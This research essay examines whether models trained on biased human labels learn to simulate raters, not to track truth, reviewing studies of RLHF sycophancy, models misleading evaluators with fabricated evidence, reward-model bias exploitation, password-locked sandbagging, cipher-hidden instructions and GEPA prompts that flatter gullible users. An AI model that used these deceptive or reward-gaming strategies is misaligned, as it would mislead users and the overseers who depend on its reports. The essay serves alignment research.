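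Political opinion had a similar effect. When the researchers asked whether politicians' statements and similar claims were factually correct, the answers from nearly every method matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. These results count against the assumption that truth is usually the most salient concept available. However, a probe trained only on statements about which of two numbers is larger could tell safe computer commands from malicious ones with an AUC of 0.87 in a model with 70 billion parameters, though only 0.67 in a model with eight billion. Neither result came from fine-tuning a whole model, so a fine-tuned checker might learn a different rule from the same training labels.

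*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* comes closer to testing questions that people can't answer. In one of its tasks, predicting a writer's gender, people's labels were only 60% accurate and pretrained models did far better. Neither prompting a model with those labels nor commercial chat training brought out its full ability. The paper's method was more successful, and because it uses no human labels, it avoids the labellers' mistakes. But it did no better than guessing when the "right" answer was an arbitrary preference for poems that mention the sun. Nothing about the model's idea of a good poem pointed to that preference, and labels would have been the only evidence of it.

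### When the graders reward the wrong thing

In the experiments with Bob and the weak teachers, the labeller's answers were fixed examples to copy. Companies also train models to earn high ratings, and a model trained this way may do more than repeat its raters' mistakes.

Sycophancy means telling people what they want to hear. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites an earlier analysis that found people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces how this preference enters the learned reward and then the model's behaviour. Early in training, whether the model becomes more or less sycophantic depends on whether answers that agree with the user earn a higher average reward than other answers.

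Training for approval can make a model more agreeable than its raters' choices would suggest, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time when two answers are otherwise equal. The usual formula for pairwise choices converts these odds of 1.5 to 1 into a score difference of about 0.4. A standard form of training then multiplies the model's odds of agreeing by 1.5ᵏ, where *k* measures how heavily training weights reward against staying close to the original model. If the model originally agreed with half of its users' mistakes, it would agree with 60% of them at *k* = 1 and 88% at *k* = 5.

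*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes a way to audit for biases that come from raters' shared working conditions. Checking whether raters agree may not reveal these biases, just as it wouldn't for two labellers with the same reviewer.

Wen and colleagues measured how training for approval affected people who had to judge the results quickly. They used two different rewards for questions about long texts and one for programs:

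| | Text questions, reward from judgements of similar answers | Text questions, reward from general chatbot preferences | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that evaluators approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The evaluators had a reason to be accurate, since on the text questions they earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. They used the full three minutes both before and after the model's training, and on programs they spent slightly longer on the trained model's answers. Their mistakes therefore probably came more from limited time and knowledge than from a motive to approve bad work. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead of approval, the model became more accurate and misled people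 far less often, so the problem was the reward rather than reinforcement learning itself.

The models fabricated evidence for wrong answers and wrote programs that were harder to read. Some incorrect programs passed every test that the evaluators wrote, although the model had never seen those tests. The model may have learnt what evaluators check, or it may only have learnt to write programs that work on simple inputs. Training rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests available, and a program that works only on simple inputs will pass most simple tests, whoever wrote them. A probe that detected deliberately planted flaws almost perfectly did little better than chance on these programs, so Mallen and colleagues' success with probes may not extend to models trained for approval.

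*Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) includes tests of a model that provides clearer evidence of aiming for its graders' approval. Other researchers had trained this model on invented documents describing 52 biases of reward models, the networks that grade answers during training. One bias was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of the biases, and it went on to seek the graders' approval in tests outside that training. It seems to have learnt to aim generally for what graders reward, as Christiano's account of the instrumental policy would predict. But the researchers had told it how the graders erred and rewarded it for exploiting those errors, so the result doesn't show what a model would learn from clean labels.

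### Training for honesty on unrelated cases

Wang and colleagues at Anthropic studied whether training models to be honest where developers can check their honesty also makes them honest where developers can't. They fine-tuned models on conversations in which the instructions encourage deception and the assistant admits it. In one conversation, an assistant told to play down dangerous faults in cars confesses when someone asks about its instructions. They then tested the models in five settings without using any labels from those settings.

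The training raised the average rate of honest answers from 27% to 52%. Adding a prompt that asked for honesty brought it to 65%. Fine-tuning on unrelated material, such as code or web text, had much less effect, so the gain did not come simply from the models losing the ability to lie. Some of the gain may come from how the researchers built the tests. In one setting, they used only questions that the model had answered falsely under pressure, so its starting score was zero.

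Two of the settings bear directly on which rule a model learns. In one, Wang and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to imitate a weaker model's maths answers unless the prompt contained a password, in which case it imitated a stronger model. Without the password, the "locked" model in effect simulated a less able labeller. The best combination of honesty training and prompting restored 58% of the unlocked performance, although nobody had given the model correct answers to these problems. Wang and colleagues caution that the locked model may have believed some of its wrong answers. But when they asked it whether solutions contained false statements, it distinguished true from false with an AUC of 0.87.

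In the other setting, a model had learnt to obey an instruction written in a cipher and to deny knowing what it said. A simulator of an ordinary reader who couldn't decipher the text would have kept denying this. After honesty training and prompting, the model revealed the hidden instruction in about 80% of cases or more. This favours the optimists, since honesty carried over to information that the imagined overseer lacked. But the cipher only shifts each letter by a fixed number of places, so people can easily solve it, and it is much less foreign to human thinking than the transistor attack on the vault.

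Honesty fine-tuning worked less well on the model that sought its graders' approval, bringing its score for admitting this to 36%, compared with 10% for prompting. It is also unclear how much a model can know about its own aims. Wang and colleagues made only modest progress on detecting lies. Asking each model whether its own statements were true gave an average AUC of 0.82, and asking a version trained for honesty raised this to 0.88. Truth probes did worse than these simpler methods.

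### The tests that remain

None of these experiments trained a model on paid people's labels with a known fault and then tested it on cases where the fault mattered. They used small networks, written rules or prompts in place of human labellers. Wen and colleagues paid people, but only to judge finished answers. No experiment varied labellers' pay to test whether the model learnt the motive that the pay created.

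The company could run such a test by paying some labellers an hourly wage and others for each error that the first-page reviewer confirms. It couldn't use only short memos, because both groups would mark those the same way. Each group's training set would need to include some long reports on which pay affects the marks, or a description of the pay in the prompt. If only the model trained on the second group's marks ignored late errors in new kinds of document, that model would have learnt something about what its labellers were paid for.

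A related experiment could measure how many labelling mistakes it takes before a model learns to simulate the labeller. The company would start with clean labels, add 10, 100 and then 1,000 that miss late errors, and record when the model began to pass such errors in unfamiliar documents. It would then repeat the test with larger models. The pessimists' argument implies that the number should fall as models learn more about people, because simulating a labeller then takes fewer extra bits. If the number rose instead, and the labellers were human, the trend Burns and colleagues found would be much harder to dismiss as a quirk of small networks.

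To test a model on questions that humans can't check, researchers need answers that arrive later, such as the outcome of a forecast or a new laboratory measurement. They could train the model on questions that experts answer well, then test it on questions where the same experts are confident but wrong. Pessimists should worry less if the model correctly contradicted the experts, especially where the right answer depended on a concept that no one had yet written about. Optimists should worry more if a model trained only on correct answers used a fact in its own work but gave the experts' mistaken view when asked about it, and if larger models did this more often. Even a long run of good results wouldn't meet the Alignment Research Center's demand for a method with no plausible failure, but it could persuade a developer who must decide how much to rely on a model before anyone can offer a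 guarantee.

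## Whether imitative generalisation works when the raters have incentives

Imitative generalisation removes the distribution shift between training and use, but people still supply the labels in D, the prior on each hypothesis z, and the answers to a sample of D'. A motive that distorts their judgement at any of these points can affect what the final network learns.

### Where a motive can enter

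If the company pays only for errors that the first-page reviewer confirms, D will include marks that miss late errors. The search then favours hypotheses that make all the marks probable, even the wrong ones. A readable z and an ordinary network may both contain the information that labellers overlook late errors, but people can read it in z and allow for it.

The company might next ask the same labellers how plausible that hypothesis is. The hypothesis implies that their work was poor, and they could lose the contract as a result, so they have a reason to call it implausible. The manager who chose the reviewer has a similar reason. Collecting fresh judgements during the search won't help, because more accurate predictions of what people say will still reproduce any consistent misjudgement.

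Even if z is right, people still have to apply it to the sample of D'. If the old pay scheme is still in force, they will also gain by leaving late errors unmarked, and the final network will learn to imitate them. A readable z makes such answers easier to challenge, but an auditor still has to read the report to see that the mark doesn't follow from it and z.

### Ten wrong labels

An illustration derived from the algorithm, with invented numbers, shows how much the prior can matter. Suppose D contains ten long reports whose summaries have late errors, and the labellers marked all ten summaries "accurate". Consider three hypotheses that fit the rest of D equally well:

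- **A:** The labels are true.
- **B:** The labellers miss late errors, but their other labels are true.
- **C:** When a table late in a report disagrees with the summary, the table is out of date and the summary is right.

C is false, but if it were true, every label would be true. Suppose people who accept a hypothesis give probability 0.99 to each label it predicts and 0.01 to any other. Each wrong label then adds about −4.6 to A's score and about −0.01 to the scores of both B and C.

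| Hypothesis | Log prior | Ten wrong labels | Total | Total if raters mark B down to −16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: labels are true | −5 | −46.1 | −51.1 | −51.1 |
| B: labellers miss late errors | −8 | −0.1 | −8.1 | −16.1 |
| C: false facts make every label true | −14 | −0.1 | −14.1 | −14.1 |

With honest priors, B wins. It is about 400 times as probable as C, and one wrong label would have been enough to put it ahead of A. But if the raters dislike B and lower its log prior to −16, C wins. More labels of the same kind wouldn't change this, because B and C assign the same probability to each.

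People would then apply C to D'. Given the bridge report, they would decide that the table on page nine was out of date and mark the figure of 40 million "accurate". The final network would give the same answers as a human simulator, and the company would also have a plausible-looking document justifying those answers.

Lowering B's log prior by 8 means calling it about 3,000 times less plausible than the rater believes it is, which few raters might do. A smaller bias can still be harmful if the company fits its scores to choices between pairs. Suppose 30% of raters always choose C over B, while the others choose B at the rate their honest scores imply. The fitted gap between the two priors falls from 6 to about 0.8. B still wins on these ten labels, but if C explained one other label that B did not, C would gain 4.6 and win. With honest raters, the gap of 6 would have prevented this.

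The calculation also assumes that whoever judges A's fit notices the ten errors. Readers with three minutes per report would miss them and conclude that A predicts the label "accurate". A's total would then be −5.1, and A would beat B. People who judge a hypothesis's fit therefore need more time than the original labellers had, or better reasons to use the time they have.

### Asking about facts instead of labels

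Even when B wins, the company can get wrong answers if it asks people to predict the labels. In Barnes's version of the algorithm, people estimate the probability of each label given z, on D' as well as on D. Someone who accepts B should predict that the bridge summary will be marked "accurate", because B implies that labellers miss errors like the one on page nine. This correctly predicts the label, but the summary is inaccurate. A network trained on such answers would be a human simulator, even though z was true.

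The question on D' must therefore be whether the summary *is* accurate. If *t* is the true answer and *y* is the label, the two are related by

p(y | x, z) = Σₜ p(t | x, z) × p(y | t, x, z)

On D, the company can score only the left-hand side, because it has labels but no certified facts. On D', it should ask people for p(t | x, z), which leaves out the labeller. Scientist AI similarly separates claims from facts.

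This also explains why C is hard to eliminate. For the bridge report, B and C give the label about the same probability, even though B makes the summary very probably wrong and the labeller very likely to miss the error, while C makes the summary very probably right and the labeller correct to pass it. The labels alone therefore can't determine which account of the facts is right.

B also doesn't supply the facts. From B, people learn not to trust labels on late errors, and they can then read page nine themselves. But if the question is whether a bridge can carry a certain load and nobody can do the calculation, z must also contain what can be learned about loads from the trustworthy labels.

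### When people and models use different concepts

Raters can judge a hypothesis only if they understand it. Christiano and colleagues objected that the best predictor may use concepts people don't share. For example, it might represent that someone has tampered with a camera, but only in ways that don't correspond to the word "tampered".

Christiano had analysed this mismatch earlier in 2021. In his simplified account, a person's model of the world consists of a set S of possible courses of events, a probability for each, and a rule for what one would observe in each. The AI's model has the same form but its own set S'. For example, the person might think in terms of rigid objects, while the AI tracks small parts that can move between objects.

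To answer honestly, the AI would work out what is happening in its own terms, use a translation *c* to convert this into the person's terms, and put the result into words. Alternatively, it could skip *c*, use its model to generate an observation, such as a video, and work out what a person would conclude from it.

The two methods differ when somebody has hacked a camera to show a cat in an empty room. A translation by *c* would report the hacking, while the alternative method would report a cat.

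The alternative method, a human simulator, doesn't need *c*, so it could be simpler even if the AI had no other use for a model of people. Christiano thought it very plausible that the simulator would be simpler, though he considered the argument shaky. He also didn't think his three-step remedy, as it stood, would handle this case.

One of his suggestions was to make *c* readable, perhaps with an unexplained network doing part of the translation, and to search for it using imitative generalisation. People would then read a guide to translating the AI's concepts, which might be easier than reading everything it knows. He found this plausible because *c* translates into concepts that people already have, but he didn't see how to turn it into an algorithm.

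Such a translation would lose information. If the AI tracks bacteria but people have no concept of them, people can learn that Alice is sick, but the course of her illness will seem random to them. Christiano tentatively concluded that this loss was acceptable, because events people can't understand matter only if they have consequences people can understand.

He gave the example of tiny machines that alter people's brains so that the people eventually choose to make more paperclips. Each change would look random to someone who knew nothing about the machines. But the AI could still report that the changes consistently favoured paperclips, and people would know something was wrong. He was more concerned about false observations, such as the video from the hacked camera.

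A biased prior could cause the wrong translation to be selected. Translating "hacked camera" as "cat in the room" would make every label true, just as C does. Raters who were responsible for the camera's security would have a reason to find this translation plausible, and a less readable translation would make it harder for anyone else to show that they were wrong.

### Instructions that reveal a bad strategy

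The closest experiment to imitative generalisation is in *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026), which studies models that exploit flaws in their rewards. Reinforcement learning stores such a strategy in the network's weights, where it is hard to read. Biddulph and Carroll instead leave the weights unchanged and search for a better system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. A commenter on their post noted "big similarities to imitative generalization" and knew of no experiments on imitative generalisation itself.

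They use an existing search method called GEPA:

1. Write an initial system prompt for the model that will do the task.
2. Run the model on many training examples and score its answers with the reward function.
3. Show the examples, answers and scores to another language model, the optimiser, and have it propose a better prompt.
4. Repeat the process, keeping the prompts that earn the most reward.

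The optimiser has to write its strategy into the prompt, since it has no other way to change the first model's behaviour. Biddulph and Carroll tested whether people could then read the strategy, using three tasks with deliberate flaws in the reward:

- **Hinted questions:** Half of a set of multiple-choice questions include a hint that suggests a wrong answer. The model earns its reward by following the hint when there is one and by answering correctly otherwise.
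- **Targeted sycophancy:** Simulated users ask about false or speculative ideas. Notes from past conversations show that some users trust AI advice uncritically and others are sceptical. The reward favours agreeing with the trusting users.
- **Word chains:** The model links words through familiar phrases, such as "rock and roll" and "roll the dice", and then criticises its own chain. A language model grades the work after reading this criticism, so admitting a weak link can lower the reward.

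On the sycophancy task, one optimised prompt specified whom to flatter by telling the model to check the notes for signs of how the user treats advice. If the user consulted doctors or lawyers, or checked facts, the model should explain that the user's suspicion was mistaken. If the user followed advice without question, the model should confirm the suspicion and cite hidden knowledge or advanced technology. The sample replies told a sceptic that there was no scientific evidence that their tiles were tracking them, and told a believer that industrial surveillance was real.

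Across all three tasks, a large majority of the GEPA prompts that caused frequent cheating also described the cheating. Models that had learnt to cheat at similar rates through reinforcement learning mentioned it less consistently in their written reasoning. On the sycophancy task, these models sometimes wrote that they didn't share the user's belief, but very rarely mentioned treating trusting users differently.

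Biddulph and Carroll then had a language model delete the instructions that described cheating. In a shortened version of the sycophancy prompt, this removed the rules for sorting users and the order to confirm believers' suspicions. It left advice about citing psychology and stress and making professional-sounding recommendations. The deletions generally reduced cheating. They also lowered the flawed reward and raised the score for what the researchers wanted, so the prompts had contained useful advice as well as the bad strategy.

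### What the readable prompts left out

In two of the three tasks, no optimised prompt earned as much reward as reinforcement learning. Showing GEPA sample answers from a model trained with reinforcement learning closed part of the gap, even when the samples didn't include that model's reasoning. Some of the remaining gap may come from strategies that are hard to put into words, and some may come from a weak search for prompts, which Biddulph and Carroll think researchers could improve considerably.

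Deleting the bad instructions sometimes left remnants that still encouraged cheating. Some of the hinted questions included a fake grading script that appeared to check for a particular answer. An instruction that called the model a "logic engine designed to interact with a grading script" made it copy the script's answer more often. On the sycophancy task, an instruction to use terms such as "Quantum" and "RFID" tended to make the model support users' delusions with pseudoscience. The models still cheated, but less than with the full prompts.

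A prompt may also fail to mention a fault that the model already had. In an early version of the word-chain task, the model often gave no criticism of its own work even before GEPA began, so the prompt didn't need an instruction to hide weak links. Biddulph and Carroll solved this by changing the user's request to ask for as many objections as possible.

The same thing happens in the calculation when hurried readers judge A. They already overlook late errors, so a z that never mentions those errors fits the labels well. Someone who checked that z for bias would find none, because the bias is in the readers who apply it.

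GEPA differs from imitative generalisation in two main ways. It uses a model instead of people to apply the instructions, and it selects prompts by reward alone, whereas imitative generalisation also scores each z by a human prior. Deleting bad instructions afterwards partly substitutes for the prior, but adding a prior to the search could change what the search finds. GEPA doesn't penalise prompts for openly describing a way to cheat. If raters marked such prompts down, the search would favour prompts that caused the same cheating in more innocent-sounding words, and the remnants show that such wording exists.

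The experiment used a language model to delete instructions, so it also doesn't show whether people with a stake in the result would delete the right ones. To test this at the company, researchers could optimise a prompt on marks made under the first-page reviewer, then ask both the labellers and outside auditors to edit it. They could then check whether the labellers keep an instruction to ignore late errors when the auditors delete it.

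### Finding a hidden influence

GEPA's optimiser can describe only patterns it can identify from examples, and a labeller's motive may be less obvious than a reward for flattery. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, searched for hidden influences in seemingly unrelated data. In one test, the data were number sequences from subliminal learning, written by a model whose system prompt told it to love a particular animal.

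They first prove that the prompt can, in principle, be identified from the data. Suppose a model with prompt *s\** produced the answers. The average prediction penalty for another prompt *s* is then the penalty for *s\** plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions under the two prompts. This divergence is never negative, so no prompt can do better than *s\** on average, and under mild conditions no other prompt can do equally well.

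The guarantee applies to unlimited data, and in a real dataset the difference between two prompts may be too small to detect. The guarantee also assumes that the model scoring the prompts is the one that produced the answers. This assumption fails when people label the summaries, and B and C remain tied because both predict the same marks.

Hu and colleagues' search method, SALVE, starts with a "soft prompt", a list of 128 vectors that replaces the words in a system prompt. Because the vectors consist of numbers, gradient descent can adjust them to fit the data. The researchers then turn the vectors into sentences by asking the model to repeat its system prompt. The first reply is often wrong, so SALVE builds the text sentence by sentence and keeps the versions that best predict a sample of the data. Christiano's proposal for searching over z also relied on numbers that a model could turn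 into text.

Of the 20 prompts that SALVE recovered, 18 named the right animal. Another method, similar to GEPA, had a language model read examples and suggest prompts, but never named the animal. The average prediction penalty was 0.523 with no system prompt, 0.410 with the original prompt and 0.437 with the recovered prompts. The recovered prompts therefore reduced the penalty by about three quarters as much as the original did.

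Another test was closer to the work of paid raters. Hu and colleagues took 740,000 existing comparisons between pairs of answers and used a small model to select the 25,000 that best matched an instruction to be extremely sycophantic. They made another selection for an instruction to be evil. Earlier research had found that comparisons selected this way appear unrelated to the instruction. Training on the selected data made all five models they tested more sycophantic or more misaligned, depending on the selection.

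For almost all the models, at least one of three SALVE runs produced text from which another language model could identify the trait. Text recovered from randomly chosen comparisons almost never revealed either trait. A search might therefore find a hypothesis like B before anyone suspects the labellers. But the researchers created these influences themselves, using instructions that could be stated in a sentence or two. A mixture of haste, pay and loyalty to a client might be harder to recover.

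The recovered text could also contain made-up claims. One sycophancy prompt included a warning that the assistant was very judgmental about carbs. SALVE selects text only by how well it fits the data. A human prior might have removed this line, but it might equally have removed a true statement that embarrassed the raters.

SALVE recovered the animal preference much less reliably when researchers created it by changing the model's internal activity instead of its prompt. In about a third of those runs, SALVE's candidate texts included one that named the animal, but SALVE did not select it. Hu and colleagues suspect that a single prompt can't express everything a model can learn through changes to its weights, so a generic description may fit better than one that names the hidden trait.

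Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026), in *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, measured how much performance is lost when soft prompts are translated into written instructions. They trained a version of Llama to do the translation, then tested the instructions on the original tasks. On average, the instructions kept 32% of the soft prompts' performance. The translator learnt from descriptions of the tasks, which may not have covered everything in the soft prompts, so this figure isn't a limit on what language can convey. But a company with a gap this large would have to choose between the version its raters could read and the one that worked best.

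### Possible repairs

The company could use independent raters, with its contractors labelling D, outside engineers judging the hypotheses, and staff with no bonus at stake answering the sample of D'. It should also fit each group's scores separately, because pooling their choices would hide disagreements between the groups. If the contractors gave B a log prior of −16 and the engineers gave it −8, the company would know to investigate the difference.

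*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) indirectly supports this, because it found that automated monitors are more effective during training when their errors are less correlated. The result concerns AI monitors, so it doesn't show how many human raters a company would need or how different their interests should be. Even with nothing to gain, engineers from different employers could also agree on the wrong z if they had all learnt the same mistaken theory about bridges.

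Changing the pay for a few labels could help more than collecting thousands under the old scheme. Suppose the company pays a labeller by the hour to read one of the ten reports in full, and the labeller marks the summary "inaccurate". If we restrict B to labellers on the old scheme, it predicts the new mark. C does not, so it loses another 4.6 and its total falls to −18.7. B scores higher, at −16.1, even with the raters' biased prior. A defender of C could claim that the careful labeller had trusted an out-of-date table, but adding this claim would normally lower C's prior.

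No experiment appears to have tested the effect of changing raters' pay in imitative generalisation. The nearest evidence suggests that paying for accuracy has limits. In Wen and colleagues' study, people evaluating text answers were misled more often after the model's training, even though they earned more for correct verdicts. Better incentives are also hard to apply to the prior, because the company has no correct plausibility scores to check the raters' judgements against.

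The company could also ask people two separate questions about each report in the sample of D': whether the summary is accurate, and what a labeller under the old scheme would have marked. It would train the final network only on the answers about accuracy. To check that people understood the difference, the company could include reports with planted late errors. Someone who accepted B should answer that such a summary is inaccurate and that the old labellers would have passed it.

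There also seems to be no direct test of this repair. The probes that recovered the truth behind Bob's wrong answers give some reason for hope, but people in that experiment didn't have to separate facts from their own past mistakes. Labellers can also lie when asked a factual question. If the first-page reviewer still decides who gets paid, they can mark the bridge summary "accurate" even after reading page nine, so the company would need to change the reviewer as well as the question.
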